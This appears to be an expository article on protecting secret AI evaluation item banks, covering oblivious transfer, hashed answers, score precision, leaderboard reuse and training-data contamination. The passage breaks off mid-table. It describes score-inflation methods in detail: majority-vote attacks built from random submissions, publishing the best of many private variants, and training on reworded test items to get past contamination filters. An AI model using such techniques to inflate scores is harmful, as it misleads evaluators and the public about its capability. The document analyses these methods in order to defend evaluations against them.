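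Somebody independent has to read the items. PeerBench asks for at least three reviews of each test and shows reviewers small random portions as images, to make copying harder. An auditor can find widespread faults from a small sample of the bank. If one item in ten is bad, 20 randomly drawn items will include at least one bad one about 88% of the time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that evaluators should be fully open about how they write, review and replace items, but keep the live items secret. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests attaching zero-knowledge proofs of facts about a hidden dataset to its hash. Such a proof might establish that 200 items carry the label "chemistry", but a person would still have to judge whether they are any good.

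Marking can also be unfair even when the draw is fair. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, had language models mark other models' answers, first without and then with the name of the model that wrote them. On questions about the politics of computer chips, the model GLM 5.1 marked answers from the Indian model Sarvam M seven points higher when given the name. On factual questions there was little difference overall. The study used 58 questions and ran dozens of comparisons, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Its remedy, which is easy to apply, is for the marker to commit to a score before the name is revealed. An evaluator could do this if the person who marks the answers isn't the one who ran the test.

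### When hiding the choice is worth it

Choice privacy makes more sense when the choice itself is sensitive. Suppose a government evaluator, acting as the receiver, buys test items from an outside seller. If it asks for three items on a particular way of attacking a power grid, the seller learns what the government is worried about.

*Priced Oblivious Transfer* (Aiello, Ishai and Reingold, 2001) shows how to sell digital goods in this way when their prices differ. The buyer pays a deposit, and the seller keeps the buyer's balance encrypted under a key that only the buyer holds. As in *Oblivis*, the seller can still calculate with the encrypted numbers. For each purchase, the buyer sends the encrypted price of the item it wants, and the seller subtracts that price from the balance.

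The seller then has to deliver the right item without knowing which one it is. For every item on sale, it picks a random multiplier and computes

multiplier × (buyer's price − item's price) + item.

Suppose the buyer has sent a price of 30, and all arithmetic is modulo 101. One item costs 30 and its content is the number 42. With a multiplier of 17, the result is 17 × 0 + 42 = 42. Another item costs 50 and contains 77. With a multiplier of 9, the result is 9 × (−20) + 77 = −103, which is the same as 99. The seller does all this on encrypted numbers. The buyer decrypts the results and finds the item it paid for, 42, and a meaningless 99. (Every item needs a different price for this to work, but tiny differences are enough.)

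A dishonest buyer might send a negative price to increase its balance. The seller can't see the price, so it scrambles each delivery with a key that the buyer can recover only if the price lies between zero and the balance. Each purchase also depends on a receipt from the one before, so a buyer that cheats once gets only noise from then on. The seller learns the size of the deposit and the number of exchanges, but not which exchanges were real purchases, because the price list includes a dummy item that costs nothing.

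Aiello and colleagues explain that the scheme suits digital goods because the supply is unlimited and the seller has no stock to count. But test items are more like physical stock, because each one loses value once a developer has seen it, and a bank that sells items this way can't tell which ones have been used up. The buyer could tell the bank which items it bought after running its test, when there may be less need for secrecy. The buyer also can't hide its concern from the developer, who will see the item during the test.

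A developer may want choice privacy when it tests its own model. If it suspects that the model leaks customers' private data, asking an outside bank for items on that subject would reveal the suspicion. The developer can pick any items it likes, even the same one twice, because nobody else relies on the score. But it still receives the items it picks, so the bank should keep the items it offers for self-testing separate from those it uses for public scores.

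*Design and Analysis of Secure Exam Protocols* (2015) describes a protocol for exams taken by people that uses oblivious transfer to give each candidate a pseudonym, without relying on a third party to keep the candidate's name from the examiner. The transfer does not involve the exam questions.

### Grading against a hashed answer

A developer that tests its own model in private still needs to know whether the model answered correctly. Sending the answer to the bank for marking may reveal which item the developer chose. If each item instead comes with its answer key, the developer gets the key too.

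*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) describes a way to check answers to questions about dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, without publishing the correct answers. Experts write questions with short answers and hash each answer, using the question as the salt. An auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who hash their own answers in the same way. The auditor keeps only the questions on which enough experts answered and their hashes agree, so it can check the quality of the set without reading any answers. It then publishes the questions and the hashes. A developer hashes its model's answer to a question and checks whether it matches the published hash.

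The answer has to match exactly, because changing a single character produces a completely different hash. This rules out essays and most programming tasks, but the method works for answers such as the standard name of a chemical.

Short answers are easy to guess. If the answer is yes or no, the developer can hash both words and see which hash matches. Salting with the question doesn't prevent this, because the developer has the question. It only stops an attacker from using one precomputed table of hashes for every question.

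Bricman's countermeasure is to use a deliberately slow hash function, so that each guess takes more time and memory to check. One suggested setting needs 100 megabytes of memory and takes about a minute on one core of an ordinary processor. Checking both answers to a yes-or-no question then takes two minutes, which is no obstacle. Checking a list of 10,000 common chemicals would take a week on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand, and AI developers have far more computers than that. A language model can also put the likeliest answers first. If the right one is among its top 100 guesses, a single core will find it in under two hours. Slow hashing therefore protects a short answer only if it is also obscure, and it protects less as models get better at guessing.

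Anyone who can check an answer without the evaluator's help can also check as many guesses as their computing power allows. An evaluator can limit guessing to one try per item by keeping a random salt secret and marking only one answer for each, but it then has to know which item it is marking. For a public score, the evaluator should do the marking anyway because, as Bricman notes, a developer grading itself against published hashes can claim any result. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make such claims verifiable. *EnigmaForge* (2026) cites a benchmark called P4Bench that uses them to keep answers private while letting the public check the results.

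## Choosing how many items to release and how much of the score to report

A one-item test exposes as little of the bank as possible, but its score can only be 0% or 100%. To learn much about a model, the evaluator has to release more items, and the developer can keep all of them. The score also reveals information about the bank, even if the developer never sees a question, so the evaluator has to decide how much of it to report.

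### How precise a score from k items is

Suppose a model would answer 70% of a 2,000-item bank correctly. The evaluator draws k items at random, without repeats, and reports the percentage the model gets right. The *standard error* is the typical distance between this score and the true 70%. With a few dozen items or more, about 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of 70%.

To calculate it, count each answer as 1 if it's right and 0 if it's wrong. The variance of a single-item score, s², is the average squared distance from the mean, which comes to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for this model. If the draws were independent, the average of k of them would have a variance of s²/k. But each time the evaluator draws an item the model can answer, slightly fewer of those remain in the bank, so any two draws have a small negative covariance, c. To find c, imagine drawing all N items. Their total is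 always the same, so its variance is zero:

N × s² + N(N − 1) × c = 0, and therefore c = −s²/(N − 1).

Putting this c into the variance of an average of k draws gives

standard error = √( (s²/k) × (N − k)/(N − 1) ).

Truong, Wang and colleagues prove the same formula in *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper about the incentives that tests create for developers. The table applies the formula to the 2,000-item bank and also shows how much exposure each choice of k causes.

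| Items per test | Standard error | Tests before fresh items run out | Bank exposed after 20 independent draws of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 2,000 | 1% |
| 25 | 9.1 points | 80 | 22% |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 20 | 64% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 5 | 99% |

Halving the error takes about four times as many items. Even with 100 items, a score of 70% means only that the model's average over the bank probably lies between 61% and 79%. If two models each get their own 100 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 6.3 points, so a ten-point gap could be luck. Giving both models the same items would make the comparison more precise, because models tend to fail on the same hard ones, but then a leak from the first developer could spoil the second developer's test.

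The factor (N − k)/(N − 1) applies only when estimating the average over the bank. It falls to zero when k = N, because an evaluator that uses the whole bank knows that average exactly. But the bank is a sample of all the questions someone could ask about, say, chemistry. To estimate skill in the whole subject, the evaluator should leave the factor out. The error for 400 items is then 2.3 points instead of 2.0, and the error for all 2,000 items is still 1.0.

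An evaluator that uses 100 fresh items each time runs out after 20 tests. If it draws every test from the full bank instead, it never runs out, but the expected share of the bank exposed after t tests is 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵗ, which is 64% after 20 tests. By the twentieth test, it would already have released about 62 of the 100 items drawn. These figures treat all developers as one. If the evaluator is confident that rival companies won't swap items, it can keep a separate count for each developer and give each one 20 fresh tests.

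### Why an unpredictable test can reward broad training

One reason to keep k small is to save items. Another, from Truong and colleagues, is that a developer that can't predict the test may train its model more broadly.

In their model, each task in a universe F has a weight for how much it matters to society. (A "task" can be a single item or a whole benchmark.) The evaluator and the developer each know some of the tasks, though not necessarily the same ones. The evaluator announces how it will choose the test, the developer trains a model to get the highest expected score, and then the test takes place.

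If the evaluator announces a fixed list of tasks, the developer trains for those tasks and has no reason to train for any others. Unless the list covers every task that matters, the resulting model may not be the best one for society.

Now suppose the evaluator draws one task in secret. The developer's best plan is to maximise its average score over all the tasks the evaluator might hold, weighted by how likely each seems. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. If the bank is entirely in English but the developer suspects it includes some Swahili, it has a reason to train on Swahili. The loss to society, compared with the best possible model, is at most 4B times the *total variation distance* between the developer's beliefs and the true importance of the tasks. B is the largest gap in score that two models can have on any task, and the total variation distance is the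 share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

So a one-item test can measure very poorly and still be a decent incentive, just as a ticket inspector who checks very few passengers can persuade most of them to buy tickets. Economists have found similar effects, as Truong and colleagues explain in their earlier paper on private benchmarks. In one economic model, an employer hides how much each part of a job counts, so the worker has to spread their effort. This can work better than the best transparent scheme if the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the employer about their own strengths.

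The earlier paper recommends publishing a full account of what a test measures, but an account detailed enough to reveal the mix of tasks also lets the developer see what it can safely neglect.

### How fast the developer learns the mix

The secrecy weakens as the evaluator repeats the test. After t tests of k items each, the developer has seen kt items and can estimate the mix of tasks in the bank. If none of the 300 items it has seen is in Swahili, it can stop training on Swahili, and it can do so without memorising any items.

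Truong and colleagues state a theorem that limits the damage. After t tests, the loss to society is at most

4B × kt/(kt + |F|),

where |F| is the number of tasks in the universe.

The theorem's statement doesn't match its proof in the appendix. The theorem describes the developer's starting beliefs with a *Dirichlet prior*, which works as though the developer had already made imaginary observations of each task. In the statement, the number of imaginary observations of each task equals its importance weight. These weights add up to one, so the developer would start with the confidence of a single observation, and the fraction should be kt/(kt + 1). The proof instead gives every task one imaginary observation. This produces the published fraction, but it also means the developer starts out believing that all tasks are equally likely, which fits the rest of the proof only if they are equally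 important. Both problems disappear if the number of imaginary observations of each task is |F| times its importance, which the paper assumes when it proves a later theorem.

The fraction depends heavily on which prior is right. With 400 tasks in the universe and ten items seen, the published fraction is 10/410, or 2.4%. Under the stated prior it is 10/11, or 91%. The general formula is kt/(kt + c), where c is the number of observations that the developer's initial beliefs count for, and nobody knows c for a real company. The bound is also loose. Society can never lose more than B, so the bound is no help once the published fraction passes a quarter, which happens when the developer has seen a third as many items as there are tasks. An evaluator can reasonably accept that a developer learns the mix faster from larger tests, but shouldn't plan around the numbers.

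### A formula for k

The evaluator can fight back by changing the mix. In the paper's model, it learns about gaps from user complaints and audits, and after each test it replaces a share ρ of the mix. The developer's older observations then go out of date, so it never has more than about k/ρ useful ones. Truong and colleagues add the variance of the score to the resulting leakage fraction and choose the k that makes the total smallest:

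total = s²/k + k/(ρ|F| + k), which is smallest at k = s × ρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − s).

For the model with 70% accuracy, s is the square root of 0.21, or 0.46. If there are 2,000 tasks and the evaluator replaces a tenth of the mix each time, ρ|F| is 200 and the formula gives k = 6.7. A seven-item test has a standard error of 17 percentage points, which is too large for ranking models.

The answer is so small because the formula adds two quantities on different scales. A 100-item test has a standard error of 4.5 points, which is a variance of only 0.002, while its leakage fraction is 100/300, or 0.33. If the evaluator weights the variance 100 times as heavily, the same formula gives 96 items. The choice of k therefore depends mostly on how much the evaluator decides to value precision over broad training.

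The researchers also ran a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. They estimated eight underlying skills from the answers of 48 AI models to its 13,542 questions, then built a pool of 400 tasks. The evaluator knew only the 90 tasks that involved none of four particular skills. The simulated developer had a fixed amount of ability to divide among all eight skills.

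The developer neglected the four hidden skills when the evaluator published its tasks, no matter how many were published. If the evaluator instead kept the draw secret, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough practice tasks came close to the best outcome for society. Over a series of 200 tests with no change to the mix, the loss to society grew, and it grew faster for larger k. When the evaluator corrected the mix, the loss rose at first and then fell. The worst combination was a large k with slow correction, which is the default for many benchmarks, according to the paper.

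The formula for k did less well. With ρ = 0.01, it recommended about ten items, while the simulation's best value was three. With ρ = 0.1, it recommended about twelve when the best value was 34, although many values of k did almost equally well. Those runs also assumed a score variance of 2, eight times the maximum for answers marked only right or wrong. Nobody trained a real model in this work, so it's an open question whether a real company would respond to a secret test by training more broadly.

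### Getting more from each item

Random draws waste items, because a strong model gets nearly all the easy ones right and the evaluator learns little from those answers. A *computerised adaptive test* uses earlier answers to choose each new item, aiming for one that the test-taker has about an even chance of getting right. In the simplest statistical model of test answers, an item provides p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0475 when p is 0.95, so one well-matched item provides about as much information as five easy ones.

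An adaptive test releases few items each time, but it chooses the most informative ones repeatedly and never uses some of the others. The problem would be worse for AI because the leading models have similar abilities and would mostly receive the same items. The evaluator also needs to know how hard each item is beforehand, which normally means trying it on many test-takers. It could use open-weight models on its own machines for this, but they may be weaker than the models it wants to test.

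Exam organisations use *exposure control* to limit the overuse of items. *Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm*, a 1993 report from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), discusses two methods. The popular one adds randomness to the choice of items. The other, by Sympson and Hetter, caps the share of tests in which any item may appear. Suppose the cap is 20% and the selection rule would choose item 12 in 80% of tests. Each time the rule chooses item 12, the computer uses it with a probability of 0.25 and otherwise moves on to another item, so item 12 appears in 20% of tests (0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2). Finding the right probability for every item takes a series of simulated exams, because holding one item back means others are chosen more often.

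Later methods improved on this. In *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009), the Sympson–Hetter method was the least effective of three methods at limiting exposure, though all three measured ability about equally well. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* describes a procedure that needs no simulation beforehand and uses almost every item in the pool. However, *A comparative study of item exposure control methods in computerized adaptive testing* found a clear trade-off between controlling exposure and measuring well.

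A cap on the rate of use suits human test-takers, who seldom take the same exam many times, but a developer may take dozens of tests and keep the items from all of them. If item 12 has a 20% chance of appearing in each test, a developer has an 89% chance of holding it after ten tests. An AI evaluator should cap how many times in total it releases each item to any one developer, probably at one.

Adaptive selection also rules out the joint random draw, because the evaluator's rule picks the items. To show that it picks items fairly, the evaluator could commit to the rule and its difficulty estimates before the test, so that an auditor can check each choice afterwards.

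### The 1994 harvest of the GRE

In 1994, the test-preparation company Kaplan attacked an adaptive item bank in this way. It sent 22 expert test-takers to nine cities to memorise as many questions as they could from the new computerised version of the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test for American graduate schools. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Kaplan Settles Dispute Over Computer Exams*, Kaplan said that some questions came up often enough for it to reconstruct much of the test.

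Kaplan then showed ETS, which runs the GRE, portions of 200 memorised questions. The figure comes from *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing. FairTest also reports that ETS's president later conceded in a deposition that one or two good memorisers could have given someone who took the test after them a substantial advantage. She was concerned that so few people had collected so many questions and that their tests had overlapped so much.

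ETS suspended the computer test until January 3, although it had no evidence that any student had cheated in this way (Deseret News, *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found*, 1994). ETS also sued Kaplan. In the settlement, Kaplan paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorise and reproduce ETS questions again (Viadero, 1998). The technical remedies were more item pools, hundreds of additional questions and more scrambling (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999*, 1995).

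They didn't solve the problem for good. In 2002, ETS withdrew the computer version of the GRE in four countries after answers appeared on the internet. CBS News quotes the chairwoman of the GRE board as saying that ETS had looked at 40 countries and found a significant rise in scores only in those four.

### Learning the answers from scores alone

Even if an evaluator could test a model without showing the developer any items, the developer would still learn the score, and enough scores can reveal the answers. Hiding the items therefore doesn't by itself make it safe to reuse them for years.

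*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this for machine learning competitions, in which entrants submit answers to a hidden test set and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. Here is a small example with five yes-or-no questions.

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Correct |
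|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden answers | yes | no | yes | yes | no | |
| Submission A | yes | no | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| Submission B | yes | yes | yes | no | no | 3 |
| Submission C | no | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Majority vote | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | 4 |

Each submission that scored above 50% agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than it disagrees. Its errors are random, so they tend to cancel in the vote. With k submissions and n questions, the attacker's advantage over guessing grows like √(k/n). On 4,000 questions, 500 random submissions should raise the majority vote's accuracy to about 58%. In their experiment, Blum and Hardt used 12,000 questions and based the leaderboard score on only 4,000. The score on those 4,000 rose, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed at 50%.

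A developer could inflate its score without anyone at the company seeing the questions. It could submit models that answer yes or no according to a hash of the question's text and a version number. Each version answers arbitrarily but always gives the same answer to the same question. The developer keeps the versions that scored above 50% and builds a final model that takes their majority vote. If the evaluator reuses its items, this model will beat chance on them.

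A serious company wouldn't do this, and the evaluator would probably notice. But ordinary development can have a similar effect. A team that keeps every change that raises its hidden-test score and drops every one that lowers it is partly selecting for luck on those items. Fresh items solve the problem, because luck on the old ones doesn't carry over. An evaluator that wants to reuse items has to give less feedback.

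### Giving less feedback

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a way to calculate how much feedback is too much. Let p be the chance that a test overstates a model's ability by more than five points when the model's developer knows nothing about the test. If the developer instead builds the model after receiving feedback that could have taken M different forms, that chance is at most M × p.

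With 2,000 items, a standard inequality puts p at no more than one in 22,000. An exact score can take 2,001 values, from 0 to 2,000 correct, so reporting one raises the limit for the next model to 9%. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts can form 1,024 patterns, so reporting them raises the limit to less than 5%. If the evaluator reveals which items the model got right, there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns and the guarantee is worthless. This is a worst case, but it shows why the evaluator shouldn't publish item-by-item results for items it plans to reuse. Rounding also helps, because a score rounded to the nearest five points has only 21 possible values. Readers lose little, since the standard error of a 100-item test is already 4.5 points.

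Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard rule called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of five points, a developer that starts at 50% can receive at most ten new scores, however many models it submits. In tests against the majority-vote attack, the Ladder's scores stayed close to the models' true performance, while an ordinary leaderboard's scores climbed. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real competition, and the Ladder changed the top ten only slightly.

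The Ladder has known weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) points out that an attacker can defeat it by opening a new account for each submission, since every account starts without a previous best. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes an attack that keeps only the change responsible for each jump in the published score. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) responds to a similar attack by adding random noise to both the comparison and the published score.

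The formal guarantees are weak for a bank of realistic size. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case error for n items is n^(−1/3) for the original Ladder and n^(−0.4) for the noisy one. With 2,000 items, these errors are about eight and five percentage points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* calculates that the original needs a million items to guarantee an error of one point, but adds that no known attack causes as large an error as the guarantee allows.

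Dwork and colleagues offer a different method for a developer that also has practice data. The developer reports its model's score on the practice data, and the evaluator compares it with the score on the hidden items. The evaluator only confirms that the two scores are close, unless they differ by more than a threshold, in which case it reveals the hidden score with random noise added. The developer therefore learns something new about the hidden items only when its model does unexpectedly well or badly on them.

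A test of the method used 10,000 practice examples and 10,000 hidden ones, with random labels that no model could predict. An analyst chose 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables by checking each one against both sets. With ordinary reuse of the hidden set, the resulting model appeared more than 63% accurate, although its true accuracy was 50%. The new method removed most of this false gain.

Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell (2018), in *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation*, apply the same idea to tests that a developer never sees. Their evaluator adds noise to the score and announces only whether the model has passed. They prove that n items are then enough to test roughly n² models, even if the developer adjusts each model in response to earlier verdicts. But the constants are large, so the theorem requires about six million items to be 90% certain of correctly classifying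 models that are at least ten points from the pass mark. A smaller bank may work well in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it.

A noisy pass-or-fail result may be enough for a safety test with a fixed threshold, but it's much less useful to a customer choosing between two models that both passed.

### Publishing the best of many private tests

A developer can also inflate its score without learning anything about the items, by taking the test many times and publishing only the best result.

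Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Developers could test several variants of a model there without publishing all the results. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. The researchers acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

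As a test, they also submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time, in the first case purely by luck.

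In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the site, disputes the size of the effect because the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They did, but a developer that picks the higher of two scores benefits from this kind of error. LMArena has a better case against the paper's simulation. Singh and colleagues give its result as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. In its own simulation, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. LMArena also argues that choosing a variant that really is better isn't a bias.

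Both sides accept that the best of several noisy scores is too high on average, and the error grows as tests get shorter. If the developer of the model with 70% accuracy privately tests ten identical copies on 100 fresh items each, the best copy will score about 77% on average. The ten tests will also use up half of the 2,000-item bank.

Singh and colleagues recommend that a leaderboard publish every result permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena said it would mark scores that followed heavy private testing as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. An evaluator with an item bank can similarly retest the winning copy on 100 fresh items, where its expected score falls back to 70%. An evaluator that already publishes every draw it starts can publish the score next to each one, so everyone can see how many attempts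 the developer made.

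## How much the seen items teach about the unseen ones

An evaluator that uses fresh items for every test assumes that a developer can't prepare for them by studying the old ones. Whether this is true depends on how much the items in the bank have in common, not on whether the evaluator uses oblivious transfer or an ordinary encrypted connection.

### What the security definition leaves out

Cryptographers prove that an oblivious transfer protocol is as good as the trusted go-between by constructing a *simulator*, a program that receives only the chosen item and must fake the developer's record of the whole exchange. If nobody can feasibly tell the fake from a real record, the real exchange taught the developer nothing it couldn't have worked out from that one item.

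But a developer can sometimes learn a lot about an unseen item from one it has seen. Suppose a bank contains two geometry questions, and the evaluator has picked one of eight solids at random and used it in both. A developer that has seen neither question has a one-in-eight chance of guessing which solid the second one is about, but a developer that has received the first question knows. The simulator in the security proof has the first question too, so the protocol still counts as secure.

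The definition of oblivious transfer has to allow a seen item to reveal information about unseen ones, because the protocol must work for any list of messages and a sender can't deliver an item without also delivering whatever follows from it. Only the people who write the items can make them reveal less about each other.

### Sixty items from twenty families

An *item family* is a group of items built on the same template, method or idea. Suppose a bank has 1,000 items in 20 families of 50, and the evaluator releases 60 items at random. Exposure is only 6%, but the developer has probably seen at least one item from almost every family.

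We can check this by calculating the chance that the draw misses a given family. The first item drawn is outside that family with probability 950/1,000, the second with probability 949/999, and so on. Multiplying all 60 fractions gives 4.2%, so on average the draw includes at least one item from about 96% of the families, or 19 of the 20.

| Items released | Share of the bank exposed | Families touched, on average |
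|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 of 20 |
| 10 | 1% | 8 of 20 |
| 20 | 2% | 13 of 20 |
| 60 | 6% | 19 of 20 |
| 100 | 10% | Nearly all 20 |

The damage depends on how much a model learns about the other items in a family from seeing one of them. Suppose a model would normally get 70% of the bank right. If its developer trains it to answer the 60 released items (6% of the bank) perfectly, its score on the whole bank rises by 1.8 points, which is 6% of the missing 30. The evaluator can remove this gain by retiring those 60 items.

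Suppose that studying one member of a family also adds ten points to the model's accuracy on the other members. About 96% of the 940 unreleased items have a family member among the 60 released items, so the model's score on those 940 items rises by about 9.6 points, even if the released items are retired.

In a more varied bank, the seen items would teach much less about the unseen ones. If the 1,000 items formed 500 pairs instead of 20 large families, only about 56 of the unreleased items would have a relative among the 60 released ones. The same ten-point effect would add 0.6 points to the score on unreleased items.

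The ten points are invented. Finding the real figure for a bank requires training a model on some of its items and testing it on the rest.

### Training on half of a benchmark

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, did this for three public benchmarks. They focused mainly on *semantic duplicates*, training examples that are worded differently from a test item but teach how to solve it.

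One test item is to find the largest amount by which the 0s outnumber the 1s in any stretch of a given string of 0s and 1s. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns this into a textbook problem, finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, includes that textbook problem and a solution. The two questions share hardly any words, but a model that has learned to solve one has the method for the other.

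The researchers split each benchmark in half. They trained the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on one half, the "seen" items, and tested it on both halves. In some runs they trained on exact copies of the seen items, and in others on semantic duplicates they had made from those items. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a worked solution for each training item. The training method, LoRA, adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. For each test item, the researchers sampled eight answers and averaged the results.

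The three benchmarks were:

- **MuSR**, of which they used 250 murder mysteries. Each is a long story with two suspects, and the model has to name the murderer.
- **ZebraLogic**, 1,000 logic-grid puzzles of the kind that ask who lives in which house and owns which pet.
- **MBPP**, 427 short Python programming problems.

They also tested the model on a related benchmark, which was TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. If training raised the score on the unseen half but not on the related benchmark, they called the result *shallow generalisation*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with a single starting score for both halves of each benchmark.

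| Benchmark | Trained on | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing extra | 66.0 | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same logic, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing extra | 36.9 | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | Nothing extra | 46.4 | 46.4 | 55.3 |
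| MBPP | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

### Murder mysteries and Python problems

On MuSR, training a model on 125 mysteries raised its accuracy on the other 125 by 21 points, nearly the same gain as on the 125 it trained on. If MuSR were a secret test bank and a developer had obtained half of it and trained a model on that half, hiding the other half would have given no protection against inflated scores.

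The mysteries are so alike because a program generated them. It starts from a tree of facts about each suspect's means, motive and opportunity, plus suspicious details that don't affect the answer, and a language model turns the tree into a story. A model that learns to check these three points for each suspect can probably use the method on every story in the set. It made little difference whether the researchers trained on exact copies, on new stories written around the same trees, or on new stories that also replaced all the facts about the innocent suspect.

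Who writes the worked solutions also seems to matter. In a separate comparison, the trained model's accuracy reached 86% to 87% when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them and 81% to 83% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini did. Those two models score 91.6% and 84.0% on the mysteries, so the trained model came close to its teacher's score in both cases. A developer that records test questions without the answer key can have its own best model write solutions and train on those.

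The results on MBPP were very different. Exact copies of about 210 problems raised accuracy by 16.6 points on those problems and 2.4 points on the others. With halves of this size, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 2.4-point gain may be noise. MBPP's problems range from computing the volume of a sphere to reversing the vowels in a word, and memorising a solution to one does not help with the other.

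Training on semantic duplicates of the same MBPP problems raised scores on the unseen half by 7.2 points and on the seen half by 8.7, a larger gain on the unseen half and a smaller one on the seen half than training on the original problems. The duplicates may have been better teaching material, because the researchers had asked Claude for several different solutions to each problem, with a comment above every line of code. The 7.2-point gain is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference, so it isn't conclusive either. But it suggests that a developer can get more out of the items it holds by rewriting them than by training on them as they are.

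The ZebraLogic results are harder to use. Training on exact copies raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half and 6.5 points on the unseen half. Paraphrases barely helped, and puzzles with shuffled clues, replaced categories and paraphrased text lowered accuracy on both halves by more than eight points. The researchers suspect that the combined changes made the training puzzles, and Claude's solutions to them, too different from the real test. They also found that Olmo 3's original training data contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word, so the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

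To check that the gains didn't come from general practice on similar topics, the researchers also trained the model on the examples in Olmo 3's data that most resembled each benchmark without duplicating it. MuSR and MBPP scores hardly changed, and ZebraLogic fell to 22.9%. This is a weak check for MuSR, because the closest examples weren't very close and the researchers found nothing like a MuSR mystery among them. So the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the model practised on murder mysteries from another source.

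### Items with duplicates in the training data already

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's training data for accidental duplicates of test items. They covered 1% of the first training stage and all of the later ones, about 260 gigabytes of text. A program converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar numbers. It then picked out the closest matches for each test item. They then used a language model to judge which matches were real duplicates.

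Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. In most of the CodeForces pairs, the two problems had different statements but needed the same algorithm.

The 100% figure for MBPP may be too high. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of certain kinds of non-duplicates, and it has many chances to make that mistake when a problem has hundreds of candidate matches. But the researchers had a stronger model recheck the matches, and about 40% of the closest MBPP matches counted as duplicates, far too many for errors of this size to explain. They also think the search missed many duplicates, since it skipped 99% of the largest datasets.

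Keeping an item secret doesn't make it new to a model. If an evaluator wrote a question about the volume of a sphere and never released it, models would still have seen the answer. MBPP is an extreme case because its problems are easy, and the easier CodeForces problems were also more likely to have duplicates. Before adding an item to the bank, an evaluator can search open training data for very similar items, but it can't search the private data of the companies it tests.

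A developer's promise to filter out test items offers limited protection. The researchers tried the filters that several AI companies have described, most of which look for shared strings of words. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. Together, the filters removed 11% for CodeForces and less than 1% for MBPP. A developer that honestly deletes every recorded test item could still train on a reworded version.

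### A smaller dose

The split-half experiments trained the model only on benchmark material, unlike ordinary training, so the researchers also mixed a smaller amount of it into a normal training set. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were real duplicates, so they estimated that around four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR.

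The clean version of the training set had 10,000 ordinary examples. The contaminated version replaced 500 of them with semantic duplicates, four for each of the 125 seen mysteries. A third version used four exact copies of each seen mystery instead. The researchers trained three base models on each version, going through the data ten times. These are the scores on the 125 unseen mysteries.

| Base model | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
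|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (7B) | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
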